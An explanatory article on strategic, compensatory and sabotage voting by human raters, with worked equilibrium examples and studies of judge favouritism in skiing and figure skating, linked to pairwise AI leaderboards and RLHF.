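# Strategic and compensatory voting in peer ratings, and what it means for pairwise AI rankings

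## Ratings by people with a stake in the result

Juries, funding agencies, shopping sites and prize committees combine several people's opinions into one score or ranking. The people who give those opinions often care about the result, and some misreport their opinions to change it. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) lists course grades, loans, telescope time and the papacy among the prizes that competitors award by judging one another. AI developers also depend on ratings. They train models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and some of the most influential public rankings of AI models are based on votes from anonymous website visitors.

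Five judges score a cake from 0 to 10, and the organisers publish the average. Four of the judges give it 8. The fifth thinks it deserves a 7 and that the others have been too generous. An honest 7 would make the average 7.8, but a 3 would make it exactly 7. The fifth judge therefore gives the cake a 3, although nobody on the panel thinks it deserves that score.

### Kinds of strategic rating

A *sincere score* is the score a rater would give if it had no effect on the result. For the fifth judge it is 7. LeGrand and Cytron's *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity* instead defines it as the result the rater would choose if the choice were theirs alone. The two definitions give the same number for a judge who only wants the cake to get what it deserves, but they differ when the rater has a favourite. If the baker's brother thinks the cake is worth a 6 but wants it to get a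 10, his sincere score is 6 under the first definition and 10 under the second.

*Strategic rating* means giving a score other than the sincere one in order to change the result. A judge who misunderstands the scale or marks everyone severely may distort the average just as much, but isn't being strategic, because changing the result isn't the purpose.

The fifth judge's score is an example of *compensatory voting*, which is strategic rating meant to offset other raters' scores so that the combined score ends up where the rater wants it. LeGrand and Cytron give the example of an eBay customer who falls out with a merchant and leaves an overly harsh rating because the merchant's existing rating is so high. Raters who haven't seen the other scores can still do this by guessing them, but the guesses can be wrong. Suppose two of the five cake judges privately favour a 7, and each expects the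 other four to give 8. Both write 3, the other three give 8, and the average comes out at 6, which is lower than any of the five thinks right.

Political scientists use a similar term, "compensatory vote", for elections (Kedar, 2009). *When Moderate Voters Prefer Extreme Parties* (Kedar, 2005) argues that voters in parliamentary systems expect bargaining between parties to dilute whatever they vote for, and often compensate by backing a party more extreme than they are. On a judging panel, averaging dilutes each judge's score in a similar way.

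*Sabotage* is under-scoring a rival to improve one's own or a favourite's chances. Olckers and Walsh illustrate the temptation with three colleagues who nominate one another for a prize, where the most nominations win and a random draw settles ties. In a version of their example, A nominates B and C, and B nominates C. C thinks B deserves the prize, but nominating B would tie them at two nominations each. If C nominates A or nobody instead, C wins outright.

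*Self-promotion* is over-scoring one's own entry, as when a designer who thinks their own T-shirt design is worth three stars gives it five. A designer who believes it deserves five stars is rating sincerely. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, point out that self-promotion helps only the person who does it, while sabotaging one strong rival with a low score improves the chances of every other competitor as well. The saboteur therefore shares the benefit with other competitors but bears all the drawbacks, including any guilt.

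In *vote trading*, raters agree to favour each other's candidates. The best-known allegation comes from the 2002 Winter Olympics. According to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*, five judges allegedly agreed to rank a Russian pair first in return for the Russian judge giving high scores to their countries' athletes in other skating events.

These kinds overlap. A contestant who gives a rival zero stars to cancel out praise from the rival's friends is engaging in both sabotage and compensatory voting.

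Compensation can also have a decent motive. A ski-jumping judge might expect a colleague to add half a point for a jumper from the colleague's own country, and take off half a point to cancel it. The panel's total is then what it would have been if both had scored honestly. Another judge, with a compatriot in second place, might take off the same half point to help the compatriot, with the same effect on the average. A third might give the same score because he thought the landing was poor. Since nobody observes sincere scores directly, an investigator can't identify the motive from one score sheet and needs other evidence, such as how the same judge scores when no compatriot is competing.

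### The parts of a rating system

Five questions describe any of these systems: who rates, what the raters see before they rate, what form a rating takes, how the ratings are combined, and what depends on the result. To pull the average down with a 3, the fifth cake judge had to be on the panel, know or guess the other scores, have a scale that allowed a 3, have a formula that counted it, and care about the outcome. If the scale had started at 6, the same judge could have pulled the average no lower than 7.6.

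The form of a rating limits how much a rater can express, and therefore how much they can misreport. Olckers and Walsh order the usual forms from least to most detailed: a nomination names one or more candidates, a ranking puts them in order, and a grade gives each a number. AI developers mostly rely on pairwise comparisons, which are rankings of two items.

An *arena leaderboard* ranks AI models using such comparisons. The most prominent belongs to Arena, a company formerly called LMArena, whose site opened in 2023. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names and draws new models for the next round. Votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least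 1,000 votes, according to the company's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Arena's newer index of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, is based instead on users' reactions and on failed commands during real work, as the company explained in November 2026.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a training method in which labelers compare pairs of a model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes these steps in detail.

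The table applies the five questions to these two systems and to three older ones. The contest is the weekly T-shirt competition that Threadless ran between 2001 and 2011, as Riedl and colleagues describe it. The grant panel is from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Scoring & Summary Statements*, from NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), explains the scoring. The review site is based on LeGrand and Cytron's 2008 account of eBay and Amazon.

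| System | Who rates | What raters see first | Form | How ratings combine | What hangs on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design contest | Community members, entrants among them | The design and the number of ratings so far, but no average | 0 to 5 stars | Mean; the company picks winners from near the top | Cash, store credit, a printed shirt |
| Grant panel | Scientists in a review group | The discussion and the assigned reviewers' scores | Whole number, 1 (best) to 9 | Mean, multiplied by 10 | Research money |
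| Review site | Buyers | Earlier ratings and the current result | Stars or another score | Usually a mean | A seller's reputation |
| Arena leaderboard | Any visitor | Two answers without model names | A vote for one answer | Bradley-Terry model | A model's public rank |
| RLHF | Labelers | Two answers to the same request | A choice of the better answer | Reward model, usually fitted with Bradley-Terry | What the trained model learns to do |

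On the NIH scale low numbers are good, so a reviewer who wants an application to fail gives it a 9. At least three assigned reviewers score each application before the meeting. If the group discusses the application, every member then gives it a final score in private, with the assigned reviewers' scores in view. Members could therefore use their own scores to offset ones they disagree with, whether or not they do. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) proposes keeping this procedure but replacing the published average with one of three categories, "most competitive" for the top quarter, "competitive" for the next quarter, and "not discussed" for the rest. A false score would then help a strategic rater only if it moved an application across a boundary.

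Threadless staff usually chose three to six winning designs a week from among those with the highest average ratings, so gaining a few places improved an entrant's odds but did not guarantee a win.

The last column is the hardest to fill in for an arena leaderboard, because the voter typically wins nothing. The companies whose models are listed do have a stake, as does anyone who works for them, invests in them or just likes them. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, observed that "billions of dollars of investment" were being judged by LMArena's scores. The site told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which models they release.

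### Turning many ratings into one result

An *aggregation rule* is a formula that turns many ratings into one score or ranking. The most familiar is the *mean*, the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. The *median* is the middle score when the scores are sorted. The *trimmed mean* is the mean of the scores left after dropping the highest and lowest.

LeGrand and Cytron use the scores that five critics on the review site Metacritic gave the 1983 film *Videodrome*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.88. The mean is 0.716, the median is 0.8, and the trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest scores, is about 0.767. Suppose these scores are sincere and each critic wants the published figure to be as close as possible to their own score. The critic who gave 0.88 can then raise the mean to 0.74 by reporting 1, but this doesn't change the median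 or the trimmed mean. The critic who gave 0.7 can lower the trimmed mean to exactly 0.7 by reporting 0.5. No such critic can gain by misreporting if the published figure is the median of an odd number of scores, so theorists call this median *strategyproof*.

*Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) gives an example of trimming from an official freestyle skiing score sheet. Six judges gave one run 60, 58, 56, 53, 60 and 42. The organisers removed the 42 and one of the 60s, and the skier received 56.75, the mean of the remaining four. The mean of all six scores would have been 54.83. Trimming more scores from each end moves the result closer to the median, which is the trimmed mean when as many scores as possible are removed.

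Rankings need a different rule, such as the *Borda count*, in which each rater puts the items in order and an item earns one point for every item below it. Suppose two raters rank three films A, B, C, and a third ranks them B, C, A. Films A and B tie with four points each, and C has one. If one of the first two raters moves B to the bottom, below C, even though they think C is worse, B falls to three points and A wins with its score unchanged.

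Comparisons of two items leave a further problem, because no rater compares everything with everything. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, deals with it by giving each item a strength and deriving from two strengths the chance that one item beats the other. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp(a) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. With a = 1 and b = 0 the chance is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%. With equal strengths it is 50%. Adding the same amount to both strengths changes nothing, so only the gaps between items carry information, and a leaderboard can start its scale wherever it likes. TTS Arena's *Ranking*, the documentation of a similar leaderboard for computer-generated speech, centres its scale on 1500 so that the numbers resemble chess ratings. In a sample of 2025 votes that LMArena's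 *Arena-Rank* uses to demonstrate the company's ranking software, the first model has a rating of 1124 and the tenth 1061. On the usual chess scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, that gap corresponds to the first model winning about 59% of its meetings with the tenth.

The software estimates the models' strengths from the votes by finding the strengths that would have made those votes most likely. If there are only two models and A has won 73 votes out of 100, the best-fitting gap in strength is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is 0.99. With many models, the strengths depend on one another, so a false vote can also change the strengths of models that were not in the comparison. For example, a run of losses for B against A lowers B's strength, and also that of a model C whose only wins came against B.

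In a single pairwise vote, nobody can exaggerate a preference by five points the way the fifth judge could, because the vote doesn't record how much better one answer is. A voter who wants more influence has to vote again, and Arena invites its visitors to vote as often as they like.

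## Working out what a false score can gain

A judge scoring from 0 to 10 can exaggerate, and simple arithmetic gives the false score that serves the judge best. LeGrand and Cytron worked this out for systems that publish the mean. They assume that every rater wants the average to be as close as possible to an ideal result, which may differ from the rater's sincere score. The assumption leaves out everything else a rater might care about. LeGrand and Cytron hoped that most film critics cared more about their professional reputations than about a film's average.

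### The best reply

Let n be the number of raters, t one rater's ideal, and S the sum of everyone else's scores. If this rater gives a score of v, the average is (S + v) / n. Setting that equal to t and solving for v gives

v = n × t − S

The rater works out what total would produce the ideal average, subtracts the other raters' scores, and gives what is left. The fifth cake judge wants an average of 7 from five scores, which takes a total of 35. The other four judges' scores add up to 32, so the fifth gives 3.

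Sometimes the score a judge would need to give is off the scale. A judge who wanted the cake to average 6 would need to give 30 − 32 = −2. The judge's best option is then the nearest end of the scale, here 0, which brings the average down to 6.4.

If A is the mean of the other raters' scores, the same formula becomes

v = t + (n − 1) × (t − A)

The rater starts from the ideal score and moves away from the other raters' average by n − 1 times the gap between the two. If the gap is one point, the rater has to exaggerate by four points on a panel of five and by 100 points on a panel of 101. In a large group, nearly everyone's best reply is therefore at one end of the scale. Each rater also has less to gain in a large group. On a 0-to-10 scale, one person can move the average of five scores by up to 2 points, but the average of 101 scores by only about 0.1.

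Some raters don't need the formula. The baker's brother, who wants a 10, should give 10 whatever the others do, and a saboteur who wants the lowest possible result should give 0.

### Five critics who all compensate

The five critics' sincere scores for *Videodrome* were 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.88, with a mean of 0.716. LeGrand (2008), in *Computational Aspects of Approval Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting*, works out what happens if each critic wants the average to be as close as possible to their own sincere score and all five adjust at once. Their best replies to one another's sincere scores are 0, 0.62, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.724. The second critic wants an average of 0.7, so they lower their score to 0.5. This brings the average to 0.7, and nobody wants to change their score again.

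The table checks each score against the formula.

| Critic | Ideal (t) | Sum of the other scores (S) | 5 × t − S | Best score on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1 |

Game theorists call such a set of scores a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing their own score alone. The three most enthusiastic critics would still have preferred the sincere average of 0.716, but none of them can restore it by scoring honestly. If the third critic returned to 0.8 while the others kept their scores, the average would fall to 0.66.

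The average has moved by only 0.016, but the individual scores are now almost useless as a guide to what each critic thinks. They look like the scores of a bitterly divided panel, even though four of the five critics are within 0.18 of one another. These scores would also be best replies for critics whose ideals were 0.69, 0.7, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.71, or 0, 0.7, 1, 1 and 1. A reader who knew that everyone was compensating could work out that the second critic wanted 0.7, the first wanted no more than that, and the other three wanted no less.

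In a variant of the example, LeGrand and Cytron lower the third critic's ideal to 0.7. The second and third critics can then give any two scores that add up to 1.5, such as 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 each, and the average is still 0.7. LeGrand and Cytron prove that every set of ideals has at least one equilibrium and that all its equilibria produce the same average.

Giving a 3 worked for the fifth cake judge because the other four judges did not change their scores. If they also adjust their scores to bring the average to their ideal of 8, the scores settle at four 10s and a 0, and the cake gets exactly 8. This is worse for the fifth judge, who wanted a 7, than the 7.8 an honest panel would have given.

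### Where the average settles

A shortcut to the settled average is to take the median of the five critics' ideals and the four points that divide the scale into fifths (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8). In order, these nine numbers are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.88, so the settled average is 0.7.

This works because at equilibrium everyone who wants a higher average is already giving 1 and everyone who wants a lower one is giving 0. Three critics want more than 0.7, and their scores alone bring the average to three fifths, or 0.6. The second critic can then put it anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, and chooses 0.7. Three ideals and one added point lie above 0.7, and one ideal and three added points lie below it, so there are four numbers on each side. If one more critic on the panel wanted a higher average, there would be one more ideal above the result. But that critic's 1 would also raise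 the average by 0.2, leaving one fewer added point above it, so both sides would still have the same number.

Sometimes the average ends up at one of the added points. In *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, Renault and Trannoy (2003) give the example of four voters whose ideals are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Two of them vote 1 and two vote 0, so the average is 0.5. This is nobody's ideal, but honest votes would have produced the same average. An organiser could instead ask for the ideals and calculate the median directly. A theorem that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1980 implies that nobody would then gain by lying.

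Unequal weights shift the added points. Renault and Trannoy rank the voters from the highest ideal to the lowest and use the running total of their weights as the added points. If the voter who wants 0.8 has two fifths of the total weight and the others have one fifth each, the points become 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average then settles at 0.6, whereas the weighted average would be 0.56 if everyone voted honestly. Cutting off one end of the scale also shifts the result. If the four voters have equal weights but nobody may vote above 0.8, the average settles at 0.4.

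*Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) gives limits on how far the settled average can stray from the sincere one in large groups. If the sincere average on a scale from 0 to 1 is μ, the settled average lies between 1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ. For a sincere average of 0.5, the settled average lies between 0.29 and 0.71, a gap of at most about 0.21, or roughly two points on a 0-to-10 scale.

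That limit is reached when 71% of raters want a film to get 0.71 and the other 29% want it to get 0. The sincere average is about 0.5. The first group can raise their scores to 1, but the second group are already at 0 and can't go lower to offset this, so the average climbs to 0.71. Moderate raters have more room to exaggerate than people with extreme opinions. If everyone exaggerates, a film that most viewers quite like and a minority hate will therefore score too high, and one that most viewers find rather poor and a minority love will score too low.

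### Taking turns, guessing and teaming up

On a review site, people rate one after another and can see the average so far. Suppose the five film critics rate this way, each bringing the average as close as possible to their own ideal without considering later ratings. If the least enthusiastic critic goes first and the most enthusiastic last, they give 0.4, 1, 1, 0.8 and 1, and the final average is 0.84. In the opposite order, they give 0.88, 0.72, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the final average is 0.56. The last person to rate has an advantage only until someone else rates.

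Letting people revise their scores can remove the effect of order. In one of LeGrand's examples, the critics start from their sincere scores and revise them one at a time, the most enthusiastic first. After one round the scores are 0, 0.2, 0.9, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.62. During the second round the scores reach the same 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 as before. A deadline after the first round would have left the film's score well below what four of the five critics wanted.

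Revising at the same moment can go wrong in another way. In the variant where two critics want 0.7, suppose all five start from their sincere scores and keep revising together. The two critics both give 0.72, find the average too low, and both go up to 0.78. Then they find it too high and go back to 0.72. They repeat this cycle forever because each corrects the whole error without allowing for the other's correction.

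A rater who can't see the other scores has to guess their mean to use the formula. As long as the resulting score stays on the scale, the average misses the rater's ideal by (n − 1)/n times the error in that guess. If the rater's honest score is also their ideal, giving it makes the average miss by (n − 1)/n times the distance between the ideal and the others' mean. Compensating therefore helps such a rater only if the guess is closer to the others' mean than the ideal is. Suppose the fifth cake judge, whose ideal is 7, gives 3 because they expect the others to average 8, but the others actually average 7.25. The cake gets 6.4, while an honest 7 would have given it 7.2.

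People with unusual opinions can choose their scores using only a rough guess of what others will give. The *Videodrome* critic who wants an average of 0.4 should give 0 whenever the other four average more than 0.5. LeGrand points out that raters' information about one another may be wrong or deliberately false. Someone who spreads a believable rumour about the other scores might change the result without rating anything.

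Raters who talk to one another can avoid compensating twice. If the two cake judges who each gave a 3 had conferred, they could have each given 5.5 instead. With the three 8s from the other judges, the total would have been 35 and the average exactly 7 instead of 6. A 5.5 also attracts less attention than a 3. Two raters can also move the average further than one can. If everyone else gives 8, a single judge can bring the average down to 6.4, but two can bring it down to 4.8.

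Such a pact stops working once everyone is exaggerating. Renault and Trannoy cite a 1994 proof by the economist Bilodeau that, at equilibrium, no group can get a better result for all its members by changing their scores together. Members who want a higher average have no room left to raise their scores, those who want a lower one have no room left to cut theirs, and the two sides can't agree on a change. The proof applies to one average at a time, so it doesn't rule out vote trading across several contests, where a judge accepts a worse result in one event in exchange for a better result in another.

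### When compensation brings back the honest result

So far each rater has pulled the average towards their own ideal. An organiser is more likely to care about the honest average, which is the mean of everyone's sincere scores. Compensation can move the result towards or away from the honest average, depending on what the other raters have done.

Let E be the total amount that the other raters have added to their sincere scores, and let d be the amount that the compensating rater adds to their own. The average of the n scores is then wrong by (E + d) / n. If the others were honest, E is zero and any compensation makes the average less accurate. If they inflated their scores, deducting E restores the honest average. Deducting more than E overshoots, but the average is still closer to the honest one than it would be without compensation, as long as the deduction is less than 2E.

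In the film critics example, a score of 0 from the first critic can move the average toward its honest value of 0.716 or away from it, depending on how the others vote. If the three enthusiasts raise their scores to 1 and the other two stay honest, the average is 0.82. The first critic's 0 lowers it to 0.74, and if the second critic then drops to 0.5, it falls to 0.7, only slightly below the honest average. But if everyone else is honest, the first critic's 0 lowers the average from 0.716 to 0.636.

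A fair-minded rater has a simpler task than the critics. The ski-jumping judge who cancels a colleague's extra half point doesn't need to know any of the other scores. But the correction works only if the half point is real and nobody else corrects for it. If two judges each take off half a point, the panel's average is as far below the honest one as it would have been above it with no correction. With three such judges, it is twice as far below. The colleague may also expect the deduction and add a full point, and the judges then start moving toward the ends of the scale, like the critics.

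The best correction is smaller when the judge is unsure about the bias. Suppose the judge is 60% sure that the colleague will add the half point. The deduction that minimises the expected squared error is then 60% of half a point, or 0.3. Deducting the full half point would still be better than deducting nothing, but it would be worse if the probability were below 50%.

### What people do when the average counts

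Real raters may not behave like the critics in the example. Renault and Trannoy point to a French training tax, under which companies choose the schools or courses that receive their money. The share each school gets is in effect a weighted average of the companies' votes. Most companies, especially small ones, give all their money to one institution, although they could divide it. This matches the prediction of extreme votes, but a small company might do it just to save paperwork.

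In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns each participant's ideal outcome and so knows which votes are false. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, ran the first such experiment on voting by averages, with participants choosing how much of a public good to provide. According to Renault and Trannoy's summary, participants did not strongly misrepresent their preferences, and the result lay between the honest outcome and the fully strategic one.

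De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, found more exaggeration. They put 168 students in Milan into groups of 21 and gave each student a position from 0 to 20. Each student then chose a number on the same scale, and the group's average was the result. A student earned 20 points minus the distance between the result and their position. The equilibrium is for everyone below 10 to choose 0 and everyone above 10 to choose 20.

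Over 25 rounds, about 44% of choices followed that prediction exactly, and between 8% and 9% were sincere. These figures leave out students at 0, 10 and 20, for whom the sincere and strategic choices are the same. Counting choices within one point of the strategic or sincere number raises the shares to about 49% and 15%. Even by this looser count, more than a third of choices were neither sincere nor the student's best reply.

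Students chose strategically much more often after practice with feedback. In the first five rounds, when nobody learned the result, about a quarter of choices were strategic. The students then kept the same position for five rounds at a time and saw the average after each round. Among those who didn't know how the positions were distributed, the strategic share rose from 30% in the first two of these rounds to 51% in the last two. The share fell again when they received a new position, which suggests that some had learned what worked for one position rather than the general rule. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, likewise found equilibrium play under averaging when the best strategy was easy to identify.

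Students also chose strategically more often near the ends of the scale than near the middle (58% of choices against 23%, among those who knew that each position belonged to exactly one person). Their guesses about the others' average were similar at every position, so the guesses don't explain the difference. Uncertainty about the guesses might, because a small error near the middle can reverse the best choice. A student at 2 should choose 0 as long as the others average more than 2.1, but a student at 9 should choose 0 if they average 9.5 and 20 if they average 8.4. The stakes were also small, since moving from 10 to 0 changed the group's average by less than half a point, worth about seven cents if the experimenters picked that round for payment.

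By the last round of each block, the average was close to 10. De Sinopoli and colleagues count this as evidence that the groups were approaching equilibrium, but honest choices would also have produced an average of about 10, because people's ideal positions were spread evenly around it. The experiment is good evidence that many people exaggerate when an average decides the result, and that they do so more with practice. Measuring how much the exaggeration distorts the result would require a group with lopsided ideals, such as one where most people want 14 and the rest want 0.

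## Telling strategic scores from honest disagreement on judging panels

Outside the laboratory, researchers don't know a judge's sincere score. A French skating judge who scores a French couple higher than the rest of the panel does may be trying to help them win. But the score may also be honest, for reasons economists call taste and familiarity. The judge may prefer the French style of skating, or may know the couple's abilities better from competitions at home, while cautious colleagues mark down skaters they are less sure about.

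Judged sport is a good place to tell these explanations apart because many federations publish each judge's marks, and because the running order and the panel's make-up affect what a judge can gain from a false score but not the judge's taste.

### Opposite reactions in ski jumping and figure skating

*Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) makes two comparisons in both sports. The first compares judges who scored the same performance, to measure how much more a judge gives a compatriot than the others do. The second compares the scores that foreign judges gave the same athlete with and without a compatriot of the athlete on the panel. An honest judge's scores should not depend on where the other judges come from.

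Judges in both sports favoured their compatriots, but their colleagues reacted in opposite ways. In ski jumping, they engaged in a fair-minded kind of compensatory voting. When one of the five style judges was a jumper's compatriot, the other four gave the jumper slightly lower scores, which left the jumper no better or worse off, according to *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014).

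*Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) reports that figure skating judges in the 2000/01 and 2001/02 seasons placed compatriots 0.45 standard deviations higher than their colleagues did, or about 0.16 points on a 12-point scale. The standard deviation here measures how far judges typically differ over one performance. But the compatriot accounted for only 25–30% of the benefit of having a compatriot on the panel, and the rest (70–75%) came from the other judges.

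Each of the other judges added only about a third as much as the compatriot, but there were usually seven or eight of them. Suppose the compatriot adds 0.3 points and seven colleagues add 0.1 each. The compatriot then accounts for only 30% of the 1 point added in total. On the score sheet for that performance, the compatriot's score is just 0.2 points above the others, and the 0.1 points each colleague added can be detected only by comparison with competitions where the skater had no compatriot judging.

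Zitzewitz took the other judges' generosity as a sign of vote trading and tried to identify the trading partners. He tested every way of sorting the ten countries with the most skaters into two blocs, leaving some unaffiliated. The best fit put Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in one bloc and France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in the other. These blocs resembled the alliances alleged after the 2002 Olympic pairs event, which he had left out of the calculation. In scores from 2003 to 2009, skaters also did slightly better when a compatriot was judging a different discipline at the same competition, even though there is no obvious reason for a pairs judge's taste to depend on who is judging ice dance. The gain was about 0.09 points, compared with 0.39 for a compatriot on the skater's own panel.

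He attributes the contrast to how each sport chooses its judges. The international ski federation picks the judges for competitions like the Olympics and tended to pick the least biased, while national skating federations picked their own and tended to pick the most biased. In BuzzFeed News' *The Edge*, skating officials said that federations want judges who will give their skaters the best scores. The explanation also fits behaviour at minor competitions, where ski jumping judges showed less favouritism than at major ones, apparently to protect their chances of judging the Olympics, while skating judges showed more. Still, it rests on two sports that differ in many other ways.

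Later work on ski jumping confirms the favouritism but not the compensation. *Nationalistic bias among international experts* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2022) compares different judges' marks for the same jumps at all World Cup, World Championship and Olympic competitions over seven seasons. The data covered 76,775 marks from 203 competitions, according to Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations*. Russian judges gave their compatriots 0.22 points more than other judges did, and the standard deviation for a single jump was only 0.3. Among the twelve countries with the most data, only Norwegian and Finnish judges showed no favouritism.

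But Krumer and colleagues found no significant change in the other judges' scores when a jumper had a compatriot on the panel, according to the abstract in the University of Tübingen's *International media features study on professional ski jumping*. This doesn't rule out compensation, because cancelling 0.22 points would take only about 0.055 from each of the other four judges, which is hard to detect. But it leaves one older set of scores as the only evidence for the best-known example of fair-minded compensation.

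The University of Amsterdam's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) estimates nationality bias at 0.3 style points or more, enough to change almost 20% of final rankings. The cause is less clear. Deutscher (2018), in *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias*, found less bias among younger judges and suggests that younger generations care less about nationality. Younger judges also have longer careers to protect, so the finding would fit a strategic explanation too.

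### Ten seasons of figure skating scores

Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, try to separate strategic scoring from honest differences in taste. Their data run from the 2016/17 season, when the International Skating Union (ISU) no longer hid which judge gave which mark, to 2025/26. They include 206,983 scores from 620 judges, covering 23,254 performances at 172 competitions.

In today's system, a technical panel identifies each jump, spin and step sequence and sets its base value. Up to nine judges then grade how well the skater performed each element and mark broader qualities such as composition. Liu and Shen calculated the total a performance would have received if the whole panel had agreed with one judge. They expressed this total as a percentage of a top score for that discipline and season, and all the percentages below use this scale.

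Their basic model splits each score into four parts:

score = quality of the performance + judge's leniency + compatriot premium + remainder

The first part is the same for every judge on the panel, so a skater's strong performance can't be mistaken for favouritism. The second part accounts for a judge's leniency, meaning a habit of marking everyone high or low. Braeunig (2025) found in *National bias in international sports judging* that half of the 34 studies of favouritism towards compatriots had not allowed for leniency.

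The *compatriot premium*, the extra amount that judges give skaters from their own country, averaged 1.73%. It was about twice as large in ice dance as in the men's and women's events, and tended to be largest for marks that depend most on opinion. Taste could produce that pattern as easily as strategy could. The premium fell in two drops, from about 2.4% in the first two seasons to 1.4% in the last five. The drops coincided with suspensions of biased judges and closer checks by the ISU, which suggests that judges can control part of the premium. However, the ISU also changed the scoring rules around the time of the first drop, so the timing is not conclusive evidence of that control.

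### A random starting order

At some competitions, mostly junior ones, a random draw decides who skates first. A judge's taste and familiarity with a skater should not depend on the draw, but strategic scoring might. When a compatriot skates early, the judge doesn't know how many extra points the skater will need to gain a place. When the compatriot skates last, the judge knows the scores to beat and can avoid inflating a mark when it won't change the result.

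Liu and Shen found that judges gave compatriots an average premium of 1.64%, ranging from 1.99% for one who skated first to 1.29% for one who skated last. If taste and familiarity have the same effect throughout the skating order, they can explain at most 1.29%. Something else must explain the remaining 0.35 points, which are about a fifth of the average premium, though the margin of error allows for roughly a tenth to a third. The rest of the premium may also be partly strategic, since a judge may want to help the last skater too.

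The weak point is the assumption that innocent causes stay constant. Judges might settle on a common standard as the contest goes on, which would shrink all their differences. In the free skate, the longer second segment, the spread of judges' marks for broader qualities such as composition shrank by 16% between the first and last fifths of the field. But the premium on the same marks fell by more than half, from 2.60% for the first skater to 1.16% for the last, so growing agreement explains only a small part of the fall. The premium on the grades for individual elements stayed flat in the same segment, and Liu and Shen have no firm explanation for that.

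### Marking down rivals

A judge can also help a compatriot by scoring close rivals too low. To test for this sabotage, Liu and Shen counted skaters from different countries as close rivals if they were within three positions of each other in the starting order. This measure works best in the second segment, where skaters start in reverse order of their results so far, so neighbours in the starting order are usually competing for similar final places.

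In that segment, judges gave their compatriots' close rivals 0.20% less than other judges did. This is an eighth of the compatriot premium, but a skater can have several rivals whose compatriots are on the panel. Three or four such judges together offset 36–48% of what one compatriot judge adds.

The timing of the penalty is the best clue to the judges' motive. Liu and Shen treated a judge's compatriot as still in contention if the compatriot was among the top three so far and had been in the top eight after the first segment. Judges gave a rival who skated after the compatriot 0.26% less if the compatriot was still in contention, but the penalty was practically zero if the compatriot was not. A judge who simply disliked foreign styles would have no reason to stop penalizing them once the compatriot was out of contention.

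Judges lowered the scores of rivals who skated before their compatriot by 0.26%. A judge who has just admired a compatriot might honestly find the next skater dull, but that contrast can't explain lower scores for earlier skaters. When the starting order was random, skaters next to each other were not especially likely to be rivals, and Liu and Shen found no penalty significant at the 5% level. In the second segment, the penalty also grew with the compatriot's chances. For rivals who skated after a compatriot still in contention, it was 0.73 points larger when the compatriot started last rather than first.

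Braeunig counts six earlier studies of whether judges penalize rivals, and three of them found a significant effect in at least one sport. One of the three, on surfing, found a similar pattern, with judges marking down a compatriot's opponent when the compatriot was in danger of losing, and doing so less when the compatriot was already ahead. That study did not control for how lenient each judge was.

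### Reacting to the rest of the panel

A judge who expects colleagues to inflate the scores of a compatriot's rivals can compensate by inflating the compatriot's score. Liu and Shen found signs of this in the second segment of figure skating competitions during the four seasons that ended with the 2022 Beijing Olympics. Judges' premium for compatriots was 0.42 points higher when all the close rivals still to skate had a judge from their own country on the panel than when none did. The premium also rose with how much those judges had favoured their own compatriots in the previous two seasons, although the data can't separate the effect of their reputation from that of their presence.

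This is weaker evidence than the penalty on rivals. The effect came mostly from junior events and did not appear in the first segment or in the following four seasons. Judges may have changed their behaviour as the ISU watched them more closely. Liu and Shen also tested many combinations of rivals, segments and scores, so chance may have contributed to the earlier result.

Liu and Shen are more doubtful than Zitzewitz about vote trading. They repeated the comparison between foreign judges' scores with and without a skater's compatriot on the panel. Their first estimate was that each foreign judge gave 0.27% more when the compatriot was there. But skater quality could explain some of that difference, because federations may be more eager to send judges when they expect their skaters to do well, and good results can earn a federation the right to send one. When Liu and Shen controlled for past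 placings, starting position, choreographer and other signs of quality, the estimate fell to 0.14%, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only the marks for broader qualities still showed a significant effect.

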